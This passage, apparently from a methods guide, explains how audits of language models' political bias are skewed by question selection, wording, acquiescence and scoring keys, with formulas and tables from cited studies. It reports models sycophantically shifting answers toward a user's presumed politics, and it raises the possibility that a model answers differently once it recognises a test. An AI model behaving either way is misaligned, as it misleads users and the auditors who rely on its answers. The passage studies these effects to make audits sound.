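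Auditors can use parliamentary voting records instead of picking questions. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, argue that selection bias is hard to avoid when experts write the statements, so they used all the motions voted on in a given period: 2,701 from the Netherlands (2022 to 2024), 10,584 from Norway (2018 to 2024) and 2,480 from Spain (2016 to 2025). They asked each model to vote for or against every motion, and placed it on a political map by comparing its votes with those of parties whose positions experts had rated.

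This removes the researchers' choice of questions, but politicians still choose what to vote on. A party can propose dozens of motions on its favourite subject, and parliaments seldom vote on matters that a country leaves to its courts or to private life. In the Netherlands, the models were centre-left on economic policy, close to the progressive parties. On cultural questions they were near the middle of the scale, closer to moderate Christian parties than to the progressive ones. Studies with the Political Compass usually place models on the left and well towards the libertarian end of the social axis. The source of the questions may not be the only reason for this difference, because Chen and colleagues tested mostly small and older models. The Swiss referendum study allows a cleaner comparison because it gave both kinds of question to the same models.

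### Half a million versions of one voting test

*Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) tested how much the choice of statements matters while holding everything else constant. Comparing frames can't show this, because the models, answer formats and scoring rules usually change as well. The study used 50 statements that political scientists from four universities had written for Doe De Stemtest, a voting advice application for the 2007 election in the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The political scientists had balanced the statements by issue and direction, and the parties had accepted them. A polling company put all 50 to a random sample of 1,000 people.

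The finished application had 36 statements. There are 937 billion ways to choose 36 from 50, so the researchers drew 500,000 sets at random. For each set, they matched every respondent to the party with the most similar answers and counted how many respondents were matched to each party.

| Party or alliance | Average share of advice | Standard deviation | Share of the vote, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
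| SP.A-Spirit (socialists) | 39.2% | 7.2 points | 16.3% |
| CD&V-N-VA (Christian democrats) | 16.0% | 4.1 points | 29.6% |
| Vlaams Belang (far right) | 12.5% | 3.6 points | 19.0% |
| VLD-Vivant (liberals) | 6.8% | 3.9 points | 18.8% |
| Groen! (greens) | 3.8% | 2.5 points | 6.3% |

The Christian democrats' share ranged from 5% to 32%, and the liberals' from 0.3% to 23%, although the respondents and the parties gave the same answers every time. Such extremes were rare among the half a million sets. In about two thirds of the sets, the Christian democrats' share was within one standard deviation, or about four points, of 16%.

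Two teams working independently would probably differ by more than this, because any two sets of 36 drawn from the same 50 statements share at least 22, while two teams starting from scratch might share hardly any. For a simple average, drawing 36 items from a pool of 50 gives only 28% of the variance of drawing them from an unlimited pool, so the standard deviation with an unlimited pool would be almost twice as large. The share of advice isn't a simple average, so this is only a rough guide.

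The simulation also doesn't explain why the socialists did so well, receiving on average more than twice their share of the vote. People don't vote on policy alone, so the party's positions may have been more popular than the party. But the 50 statements could also have suited the socialists, and reshuffling the same statements can't rule this out. Walgrave and colleagues accept that another batch could have an entirely different built-in bias. The standard deviations in the table measure sampling error within one frame and don't include any coverage error.

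Weighting each statement by the attention that a party's manifesto gave to the issue made the results less stable. The average standard deviation rose from 4.3 to 5.5 points, and the liberals' rose from 3.9 to 8.4. With such weights, a party's result depends heavily on whether a few important statements happen to be in the set.

Real voters have had the same problem. Before the 2006 Dutch election, only 43% of respondents who used two rival voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, got the same advice from both. StemWijzer matched 28% of users with the Socialist Party, while Kieskompas matched 12%. The two applications also score answers differently, so the choice of statements may not explain all of the disagreement.

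An auditor who gives a model one set of statements and reports which party its answers are closest to is like a single voter taking one version of the test.

### Keeping only the partisan questions

Some auditors deliberately use only the questions on which the parties disagree most. In the baseline audit by Törnberg and Schimmel, the six models were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63% of all 1,540 Pew items, but on 75 to 82% of the 293 items with the largest differences between the parties (more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1). The range was 70 to 77% for the 500 most partisan items, which the researchers later used in their experiment on the questioner's identity.

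We can use the midpoints of these ranges to estimate the figure for each layer of items separately.

| Pew items, from most to least partisan | Closer to Democrats, approximately |
|---|---|
| First 293 | 79% |
| Next 207 | 66% |
| Remaining 1,040 | 54% |
| All 1,540 | 60% |

It would be easy to conclude that the models lean further left on the most divisive subjects, but a model with exactly the same lean on every item could produce this pattern. Suppose that the average Democrat stands at 0 on an item and the average Republican at $g$. The model's position is the Democratic average plus a random deviation with standard deviation $s$, since no model agrees with a party on every detail. The model counts as closer to the Democrats whenever its deviation is less than half of $g$. If the deviations follow a bell curve, the probability is

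$$P(\text{closer to Democrats}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{2s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. With $s = 0.2$, the probability is 55% when the parties are 0.05 apart and 77% when they are 0.3 apart. If the parties hardly differ on an item, the nearer party is almost a matter of chance, and adding many such items pulls the overall share towards 50%.

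Two auditors could therefore test the same model on questions from the same survey programme, and one could report that the model sides with Democrats on three fifths of them while the other reports four fifths. Both would be right, because the smaller figure covers the topics Pew asked about and the larger one covers only the most partisan of those topics. Readers can compare such shares between audits only if they know how partisan the questions were.

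Selecting questions by partisanship magnifies an existing lean but doesn't create one. A model that stood halfway between the parties, with deviations in both directions, would be closer to Democrats on half of the items at any value of $g$. In the Pew data, the share of items closer to Democrats was above half in all three layers, so the Democratic lean doesn't depend on the auditor's cutoff for partisanship. Selecting by topic is a bigger problem because it can change the direction of the gap. Grok, for example, got more approval from liberals on abortion and from conservatives on deportation.

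### The margin of error for a set of questions

Even with a well-chosen frame, an audit that uses only some of the items has sampling error. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert H. Clark criticised experiments with the same problem, in which researchers tested many people on a small set of words and then drew conclusions about language in general. If people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, the difference may come from the particular words chosen. Testing more people makes the result for those 40 words more certain, but doesn't show whether it holds for other words.

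Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments to see how often the usual tests would report an effect that didn't exist. In extreme cases, tests that accounted for variation among people or among words, but not both, reported false effects at least ten times as often as they should have. A test with an intended error rate of 5% would then report a false effect at least half the time.

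The same reasoning gives a margin of error for an audit. Suppose that an auditor draws $n$ items at random from a frame and puts each one to the model $r$ times. The result for item $i$ on run $j$ is $\mu + t_i + e_{ij}$, where $\mu$ is the model's average over the whole frame, $t_i$ is how much the item differs from that average, and $e_{ij}$ is how much the run differs from the item's usual result. The average over all answers contains $n$ values of $t$ but $nr$ values of $e$. If these are independent, its variance is

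$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n\,r}$$

More runs shrink only the second part.

Suppose a model gives the left-leaning answer to 80% of the 30 items in an audit. If it answers each item the same way every time, all of the variance lies between items and equals 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The standard error is then √(0.16/30), or 0.073, and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about ±14 percentage points. The share over the whole frame could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 94%.

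If the model sometimes changes its answer, repeating the questions helps a little. The figures below assume that 0.14 of the variance lies between items and 0.02 between runs.

| Items | Runs per item | Total answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | ±14.3 points |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | ±13.5 points |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | ±13.4 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | ±4.5 points |

An auditor who can collect only 300 answers should use 300 different items. It is realistic to assume that a model's answers vary little between runs, at least for multiple-choice questions. When Törnberg and Schimmel put 500 Pew items to their models four times, the most common outcome was that a model chose the same letter all four times.

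IssueBench covers 212 issues, but it compares models with American voters on only 20 of them. Röttger and colleagues found data on voters' opinions for only those 20, on a website where volunteers vote on political questions. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on 17 of the 20. With 1,000 templates and five answers to each prompt, every model wrote 100,000 texts on these issues in their neutral framing, but the sample size for this comparison is the number of issues, 20. If the issues were a random sample, the 95% interval around 17 out of 20 would run from 62% to 97%. The whole interval is above one half, but it is too wide to show how strong the lean is. Röttger and colleagues say it is unclear whether the 20 issues represent American politics.

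Including several items on the same subject widens the margin of error further, because a model that leans one way on one question about guns will probably do the same on the next. Survey methodologists correct for the same problem when they interview several people in one village. If every topic has $k$ items and the correlation between items on a topic is $\rho$, the correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (k-1)\rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, OpenAI's 500 prompts, five to a topic, would give about as much precision as 167 independent ones. The 1,540 Pew items come from 15 surveys, about 103 per survey. Even a correlation of 0.05 within surveys would make them equivalent to roughly 250 independent items and widen the margin around a share of 60% from 2.4 to 6 points.

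Raaijmakers and Schrijnemakers (1999), in *How to deal with `the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy'*, disputed Clark's argument, pointing out that experimenters can control the variation between items by matching them. As Schuurman (2011) summarises the reasoning, the standard tests go wrong if the words in each condition are a separate random sample, but researchers often pair words of similar length and frequency, which removes much of the difference between conditions. Auditors do something similar when they write left and right prompts on the same topics. A topic that is hard for the model then lowers both averages and has little effect on the gap between them. However, the pairs are still a sample of topics, and a different set of topics could produce a different gap.

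*Statistical inferences* distinguishes narrow inference, in which researchers care only about the items they have, from broad inference, in which they want to generalise to others. An auditor who wants to know how a model would have voted on the Dutch motions of 2022 to 2024 has all of them, so the result needs no margin of error for the choice of items. Predicting the model's votes in the next parliament does require one, and the formula gives only its minimum size, because the next parliament will debate different subjects. The formula also gives only a minimum for most other audits, since their items are seldom drawn at random. An auditor can find out how much the item writer matters by using a crossed-writer design, in which several writers draft questions from the same frame.

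## How wording and the apparent questioner move the answer

Two writers can get different answers from the same model on the same topic, because their wording affects the answer and hints at who is asking. Survey researchers test for wording effects with a split sample, in which they give each of two versions of a question to a random half of the respondents and attribute any difference in the results to the wording. Auditors can test this more easily, by giving both versions to the same model in separate conversations.

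### Faults that pollsters know

A loaded premise is an assumption that pushes the respondent towards one answer. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule in Iraq, but only 43% did when the question added "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties". Changing a few words can be enough to shift answers. In 2005, 51% favoured letting doctors give terminally ill patients "the means to end their lives", but 44% favoured letting doctors help them in "committing suicide".

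In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) measured how question wording changed the answers of ten language models. They wrote some pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Other pairs contained opposing premises, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. On a five-point scale, answers to the paired questions differed by 0.74 points on average for contested terms and 1.14 points for opposing premises.

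Changing only the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of its multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. An auditor therefore can't remove the effect of a loaded word by comparing two models on the same items, because the word may change one model's answer but not the other's.

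A false choice forces respondents to pick between options that don't cover what they think or that aren't evenly matched. In January 2002, Pew Research Center asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 52% chose domestic policy. When "the war on terrorism" replaced "foreign policy", only 33% did. The Political Compass has a similar problem because it offers no middle option on whether controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment. A model that rates the two equally still has to give an answer that counts as left or right.

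Double-barrelled statements combine two claims. One Political Compass statement is that nobody chooses their country of birth, so it is foolish to be proud of it. A patriot can accept the first claim and reject the second, but the quiz records only one answer. The prompts Chalkidis used to represent the two sides of the climate debate have the same fault. One side holds that climate change is severe and the policy response is inadequate, and the other that it is not severe and the response is adequate. Neither fits someone who thinks climate change is severe but the response is adequate.

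### How a habit of agreeing becomes a political lean

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, tested for it by reversing the statements in surveys. For example, some respondents judged the statement that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and others judged the statement that he did not. Without acquiescence bias, the share who call the first statement true should equal the share who call the second one false. The two shares differed on most of the 53 questions, which were asked in the United States and China. In the worst cases, the usual wording inflated the estimate of a belief by 40 or 50 percentage points.

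People who called themselves very conservative showed more of the bias than less ideological people did, and so did strong liberals. Reversing the statements halved the difference between the parties on some beliefs. Some of the partisan gaps in conspiracy belief may therefore come from the agree-disagree format as well as the choice of theories.

In a political questionnaire, a statement is left-keyed if agreement counts as a left-wing answer and right-keyed if it counts as a right-wing one. Suppose that a share $p$ of the statements is left-keyed, and that a model with no political views agrees with a share $A$ of the statements from each side. It gives a left-wing answer when it agrees with a left-keyed statement or disagrees with a right-keyed one. The share of left-wing answers minus the share of right-wing answers is then

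$$\text{false lean} = (2p - 1)(2A - 1)$$

If 70 of 100 statements are left-keyed, the results are as follows.

| Statements the model agrees with | Left-wing answers | Right-wing answers | Apparent lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46 | 54 | 8 points right |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | none |
| 60% | 54 | 46 | 8 points left |
| 80% | 62 | 38 | 24 points left |
| 100% | 70 | 30 | 40 points left |

If a test has equal numbers of left-keyed and right-keyed statements, the false lean is zero however often a model agrees. The Political Compass has more right-keyed statements, especially on its social axis, where Törnberg and Schimmel counted 25 right-keyed and 10 left-keyed. A model that agreed with 60% of each kind would look about 9 points more right-wing on that axis than it is.

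Models may not share people's tendency to agree too readily. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models tasks about legal texts in several wordings. In the neutral wording, the model chose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void". In the others, it answered yes or no to whether a clause was valid, or said whether it agreed or disagreed that the clause was valid. On the English tasks, GPT-4o rejected the first label 37% of the time in the neutral wording but 63% when it had to answer yes or no.

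The models in Braun seem to have been biased against the statement in front of them, which fits the counts better than Braun's conclusion that models are biased towards the word "no", whatever it means. When GPT-4o was asked whether it disagreed, it rejected the label 57% of the time, which meant answering "yes". All five models also rejected the first label more often in every yes-or-no wording than in the neutral one. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish, and these models are now old. But a model that behaved this way on a mostly left-keyed questionnaire would look more right-wing than it is.

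Auditors should therefore measure the bias instead of assuming its direction. They can put each statement and its reversal to the model. If the bias adds $b$ to agreement with both versions, and the model's true rate of support for the original is $\pi$, the model will accept the original at a rate of $\pi + b$ and reject the reversal at a rate of $\pi - b$. The average of the two rates is $\pi$, and half the difference is $b$. For example, if a model accepts a statement 60% of the time and rejects its reversal 40% of the time, its true support is 50% and the bias is 10 points. Hill and Roberts use this correction for people. It works only if the bias is equally strong for both versions and the reversal is a true opposite, which can be hard to write.

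### Are OpenAI's charged prompts equally charged?

Open-ended prompts avoid the keying problem because the model doesn't have to agree or disagree, but they can still contain loaded premises. OpenAI deliberately included such premises in the charged versions of its prompts and has published the charged prompts about the Mexican border. The charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity the most across its model families.

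| | Charged liberal prompt | Charged conservative prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Border policy is racist, and children die while seeking asylum | Invaders are entering the country, and "we're losing control" |
| Accusation | The country pays for racism while children die | Migrants are invaders, and the country is failing to stop them |
| Request | Explain why "we" fund this policy | Explain why "we" don't use the military |

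A fair answer to the liberal prompt has to explain the case for border spending to a user who has just called it racist. A fair answer to the conservative prompt can discuss the law and the cost of using troops without defending anyone against a charge of racism. But "invaded" is at least as strong a word as "militarization", so readers could reasonably disagree about which prompt is more charged.

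The prompts about family are further apart, differing in what they ask as well as in their slant. The liberal one accuses conservatives of using "family values" as cover for "stripping women of basic human rights". The conservative one asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse, and doesn't mention liberals. The neutral one is "Are young moms happy?", which isn't about reproductive rights.

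OpenAI reports no check that its charged liberal and charged conservative prompts were equally provocative, so we can't attribute the gap it found between them to the models. The gap appeared across model families, but every model answered the same prompts, so this doesn't rule out a difference in the prompts themselves. OpenAI's finding that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones is more secure, because both generations answered the same prompts.

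Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a similar asymmetry. Wording from one side of an issue moved the models 0.74 points from their baseline, while wording from the other moved them only 0.23. The larger shift came from the side that the models also moved towards when the user was identified as liberal. However, the baseline came from different questions, taken from national election surveys. If neutral versions of the researchers' own questions would have scored a quarter of a point higher than the survey questions, both shifts would have been about 0.49 points.

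To show that a model yields more to liberal pressure than to conservative pressure, an auditor would need people from both sides to rate how charged each prompt is, and then compare the model's answers to liberal and conservative prompts with equal ratings.

### Templates against prompts written by a model

Neutral prompts can also lead a model towards one side. IssueBench inserts its issues into fixed templates. Chalkidis tested whether this method affects the result, and added templates such as "What is your opinion on X?". The study covered immigration, climate change, AI adoption, and the conflicts in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. For each topic it used 450 templated prompts and 450 prompts that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing real examples. A third of each set was neutral, and the rest took a side.

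Three people and three models first ranked the prompts in each set by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Each set contained one real prompt from a chat log, one templated prompt and one model-written prompt.

| Type of prompt | People: share of first places | People: average rank | Models: share of first places | Models: average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 39.2% | 1.25 | 39.5% | 1.71 |
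| Templated | 24.7% | 1.53 | 15.5% | 2.26 |
| Model-written | 36.1% | 1.26 | 45.0% | 1.56 |

People hardly distinguished the model-written prompts from the real ones, and both people and models found the templated prompts least realistic. Their average ranks aren't comparable, because people gave tied ranks in 83% of cases. But the models agreed with one another much more than the people did, and ranked templates first less often. A model that recognises a test might answer it differently than it would answer a user, although Chalkidis did not test whether this happened.

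GPT 5.4 mini then answered both kinds of prompt, and three other models scored its answers from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral. These are its average scores on three of the topics for prompts meant to be neutral, with the templated result first and the model-written one second.

| Topic (meaning of the sign) | Asking for information | Asking for an opinion | Asking for help with writing |
|---|---|---|---|
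| Climate change (− favours urgent action) | −1.63 / −0.39 | −1.03 / −0.30 | −1.56 / −0.06 |
| Ukraine (+ favours Ukraine) | 0.79 / 0.06 | 1.16 / 0.26 | 1.36 / 0.02 |
| Immigration (− favours more openness) | 0.00 / −0.02 | −0.09 / −0.02 | −0.46 / 0.00 |

Across all six topics and three tasks, the answers were 0.48 points from neutral with templated prompts and 0.07 with model-written ones. Climate change and Ukraine accounted for 85% of the difference. Grok 4.3 showed the same pattern, with averages of 0.36 and 0.05. Templated and model-written prompts also gave different results when they took a side, but neither type consistently made the model look more partisan.

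Chalkidis attributes the difference to the phrases in the templates. The neutral phrase for climate change was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which can suggest to a model that the problem is serious and requires action. For Ukraine it was "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine". In a separate test, human readers also took phrases of this kind to favour one side. They recognised the intended stance less reliably in templated prompts (an agreement score of 0.69, where 1 is perfect) than in model-written ones (0.97).

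The templates probably exaggerate the lean, but the model-written prompts are not necessarily a better measure, because they could hide some of it. The neutral examples among these prompts include "What was the Kyoto Protocol?" and a request to explain the Budapest Memorandum, a 1994 agreement on Ukraine's security. A model can answer both without revealing a view on climate policy or the war, so a score near zero may mean that the model is balanced or just that the question was easy to answer neutrally. Chalkidis also told Claude to make the prompts from the two sides equally intense, but did not check whether they were.

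### How an item reveals its author

A user who writes "racist border militarization" is almost certainly on the left, and a model can infer this as easily as a person can. A question's format also gives clues about who is asking. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked their models to describe the person asking a Pew question, 94% of the 353 descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic or survey analyst. In 91% of them, the models cited the multiple-choice format as the reason.

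Language models tend to be sycophantic, meaning they adjust their answers to suit the user. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated two possible causes, the user's political identity and the user's stated opinion. They gave 13 models news items on 450 political dilemmas, and added a description of the user's political type, a statement of opinion, both, or neither. Other models rated the answers on a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right).

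All 13 models moved towards the user's presumed politics even when the user had expressed no opinion. Kimi K2.5's answers to right-wing and left-wing users were 15.8 points apart, compared with 4.6 for Llama 3.3 70B. When the user gave an opinion but no identity, Llama's answers differed by 10.3 points in the direction of the opinion, while Kimi's moved 5.2 points against it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the identity and opinion rankings was −0.76. When the user gave both, the models moved less than the two separate effects would suggest. The effect of identity may be inflated, because the instructions described the user's background and told the model that it was preparing an analysis for that person. A model could interpret this as a request to tailor the answer.

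A charged prompt usually contains both an opinion and clues about who is asking. Models differ so much in how they react to each that the same wording mistake could make one model look more left-wing and another look unchanged or even more right-wing.

Sycophancy can also produce acquiescence. If a model treats a statement as its author's belief and gives the answer most likely to please the author, it will agree with left-keyed and right-keyed statements alike. On a questionnaire with 70% left-keyed statements, such a model would appear to lean left.

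### Changing only the person who asks

Törnberg and Schimmel kept the questions the same and changed only the apparent questioner. Their study collected 30,990 responses from six models, including the baseline audit. The experiment used the 500 most partisan Pew items and the two political quizzes. One condition introduced each question with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another identified the asker as a progressive Democrat, and the default condition had no introduction.

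| Apparent asker | Pew items on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative asker reduced the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most items. On the Political Compass, five of the six moved from the left half of the scale to the right half, while GPT-4o moved right but stayed in the left half. An introduction from a university researcher auditing AI changed the Pew results by no more than 5 points.

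The experiment mainly measured the distance between a model's answers and those of each party's supporters. On average, the conservative asker moved the models' answers 0.081 closer to those of Republicans, while the progressive asker moved them only 0.010 closer to those of Democrats, making the rightward shift about 8 times as large.

One explanation for this asymmetry is a ceiling. A model that already gives the typical Democratic answer can't get much closer to Democrats but has plenty of room to move towards Republicans. To see how much the ceiling matters, we can take the midpoints of the ranges in the table (89%, 73.5% and 28.5%) and measure the same shifts in other ways.

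| Measure of the shift | Progressive asker | Conservative asker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the party's supporters | 0.010 | 0.081 | 8 |
| Share of items, in percentage points | 15.5 | 45 | 2.9 |
| Share of items, in log-odds | 1.07 | 1.94 | 1.8 |
| Part of the available room | 58% | 61% | about 1 |

The last row compares each shift with the largest one possible. The progressive asker raised the share by 15.5 of a possible 26.5 points, and the conservative asker lowered it by 45 of a possible 73.5. By this measure, the models accommodated both askers about equally. The figure of 8 describes the distances correctly, but it doesn't show that models are eight times as willing to please conservatives.

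Törnberg and Schimmel accept the ceiling explanation and use it to argue that models don't resist conservative users in particular. They point out that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. This is weak evidence on its own. With only six models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from just below zero to 0.98. Each model's movement is also measured from its default position, so if all six had ended up at the same place, those that started furthest left would have moved the most.

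A ceiling doesn't explain the lean either, because a model can only be near the left-hand limit if its default answers are already left-wing. It is still disputed whether the models give those answers because they assume the auditor is left-wing. To test this, Törnberg and Schimmel took the 30 most partisan items and asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. The models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the asker wasn't introduced, compared with 87% when the asker was introduced as progressive and 19% when introduced as conservative.

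This result fits the idea of an imagined left-wing auditor, but a simpler possibility is that the models consider the Democratic answer correct and assume the asker wants the correct answer. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models rated the default asker's politics at 3.9 on average, almost exactly in the middle.

Introductions from ordinary people are a better test of whether the lean is mainly a response to academics. Törnberg and Schimmel had the models answer the same 30 items for an "ordinary American", a student doing homework for a civics class, and a retiree filling in a survey. If academics were the main cause, the lean should have shrunk for the retiree. Compared with the default, the retiree moved the models 0.032 further from Democrats and the ordinary American 0.035, while the conservative Republican moved them 0.469. The student made almost no difference.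 The models may answer nearly everyone as if they wanted a Democratic answer, but the simpler conclusion is that most of the default lean doesn't depend on an academic questioner.

The conservative introduction may also have worked partly as an instruction. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can sound like a request to answer as a conservative Republican would. Törnberg and Schimmel concede that this almost certainly contributed to the shift to the right. They also tested an introduction without this ambiguity, in which the questioner claimed to be a researcher from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The models again moved to the right, but less.

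### What happens in people's own accounts

Few users state their party before asking a question, but a chatbot may have inferred their politics from earlier conversations. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives preliminary results from a field audit by researchers at Princeton University. In the last four days before the 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races used their own accounts to ask it about candidates, the administration, voting and local election news. Each question was asked four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two other models rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which ones had used memory.

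With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. The Algorithms+Elections Project found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and thinks the slant comes from what the answers emphasise.

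We can't convert this figure into the percentage points used in the asker experiment, but the effect is clearly much smaller. Törnberg and Schimmel stated the user's politics immediately before the question and made the model choose a letter. In the field audit, ChatGPT had to infer the user's politics from old conversations, many of which may not have mentioned politics, and could write a balanced answer of any length. The audit may also understate the effect of personal information, since models often receive a user's name and approximate location even when memory is off.

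Memory can also have a large effect on a few people even when its average effect is small. One Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the rating was −3, and ChatGPT recommended the Democratic candidate. For most users, though, memory changed the slant so little that an audit without it should come close to what they see. An audit is a poorer guide for users who state their politics in the question. Item writers whose wording shows their own politics also reveal a political leaning to the model, as those users do.

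## Questions that assign one side a fringe position

A question can treat the two sides unequally even if it contains no loaded words and no hints about the asker. Suppose an auditor asks whether the country should invade its neighbours, and counts "no" as the left-wing answer and "yes" as the right-wing answer. Most people on the right would also say no, so the auditor will score nearly every model as left-wing. This question has a mismatch in extremity, meaning that the answer it assigns to one side is far less popular with that side's supporters than the other answer is with theirs.

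In June 2026 The Washington Post published a test of six chatbots, which led to a dispute over whether its questions assigned one side a fringe position. A critic repeated the test on two of the models and removed the disputed features in steps, so we can estimate how much of the result came from the questions and how much from the accompanying instructions.

### Where the questions came from

The Post took its 30 questions from the study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University ran the study to find out how much political slant the public sees in chatbots. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the participants made 180,126 evaluations of anonymous answers, about 18 each. Grimmer explains in Fox Business'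 *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that participants compared two answers, said whether one, both or neither was biased, and then gave the direction of any bias. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that participants could also suggest questions, and that the researchers added some of them.

OpenAI's o3 had an average slant of −0.17, where a negative figure means a slant towards the Democrats. People saw its answers as left-leaning on 27 topics and neutral on three. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and people saw its answers as slanted towards the Democrats on six topics, towards the Republicans on three and towards neither on 21. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in all eight companies' models in the study, and Democrats saw one in seven companies' models.

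Because the public judged the answers, the researchers didn't have to decide which position on each question belonged to which party. This partly protects the results from questions that assign one side a fringe position, since a Republican who opposes foreign conquest has little reason to see an answer against it as slanted.

### What the Post changed

The Post kept the questions but replaced the public's ratings with a scoring key. It labelled each answer as giving only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both, so someone had to decide which arguments belonged to which side. It also told the models to answer in no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports results that match whole numbers of answers out of 30.

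| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | Number out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 80% | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 21 |
| Arya (Gab) | 50% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 43% | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 2 |

GPT-5.5 gave only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, and it presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Grok gave more right-only answers than any other model, but it gave even more left-only answers.

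OpenAI's models were the furthest left and Google's the closest to neutral in both the Post's test and the 2025 study, but DeepSeek's and xAI's positions changed. In 2025, people saw DeepSeek's models as, on average, indistinguishable from neutral, and xAI's as the second most slanted to the left. A year later, DeepSeek's new model was second furthest left by the Post's measure, and xAI's Grok gave the fewest left-only answers after Gemini. Both the models and the scoring had changed, so the results don't show which caused the shifts.

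### Conquest, Russia and the unions

One of the Post's questions was whether the United States should "use its military to conquer new territories for resources". The scoring key counted arguments for conquest as right-leaning. The critic objected that most Republicans would reject this position, and would also reject the right-coded answers that Russia is an ally, that labour unions should be illegal, and that America needs authoritarian rule.

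Polls support the objection about conquest. Early in 2026, when President Trump was talking about taking over Greenland, YouGov (2026) asked Americans about this and about expanding the country's territory in general. Let $D_i$ be the share of Democrats who give the left-coded answer to question $i$, and $R_i$ the share of Republicans who give the right-coded one. A simple measure of the mismatch in extremity is then

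$$\text{mismatch}_i = D_i - R_i$$

A large positive value means the right-coded answer is the more extreme one. If "yes" counts as right-wing, YouGov's figures give these results.

| Question | Democrats answering no | Republicans answering yes | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Greenland by military force? | 87% | 15% | 72 points |
| Expand US territory, even by force? | at least 71% | 11% | at least 60 points |
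| Expand US territory at all? | 71% | 49% | 22 points |

On the Greenland question, 60% of Republicans opposed using force and 15% supported it. An auditor who asked Republican voters this question and scored their answers by the key would find that they leaned left by 45 points.

Other polls found similar results. In a later January poll with The Economist, YouGov (2026) found Republicans against a military takeover by 52% to 22%, and a poll reported by ABC News (2026) found 68% of Republican voters opposed. But removing force from the question about expansion raised Republican support from 11% to 49%, and 52% of Republicans supported buying Greenland. A question about expansion without force would have tested whether a model could present a view that many Republicans hold.

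Of the six models, only Gemini offered an argument for military expansion, which was that it could strengthen the economy. Even Arya, which Gab says it built on "conservative principles", offered none and got a left-wing mark. That mark may reflect a flaw in the key, although Arya was also left-only on half of all the questions.

Phan and colleagues' instructions to a grader model list "nut-picking", representing a group by its most extreme or embarrassing members, as a form of bias. They apply the term to a chatbot's answers, but it also fits a question writer who uses conquest to represent the views of the right. The same can happen to the left with defunding the police, another topic in the study. If few Democrats support it, a model that argues only against it will look more right-wing than it is.

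The Post may have asked about conquest because Trump had said he was willing to use force to take Greenland. An auditor may want to know how chatbots handle a president's positions even when few voters share them. But a model's refusal to defend such a position is weak evidence of how it treats the views of ordinary Republicans, so an auditor should report results on these questions separately from results on questions about views that many Republicans hold.

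### Faults that popularity does not reveal

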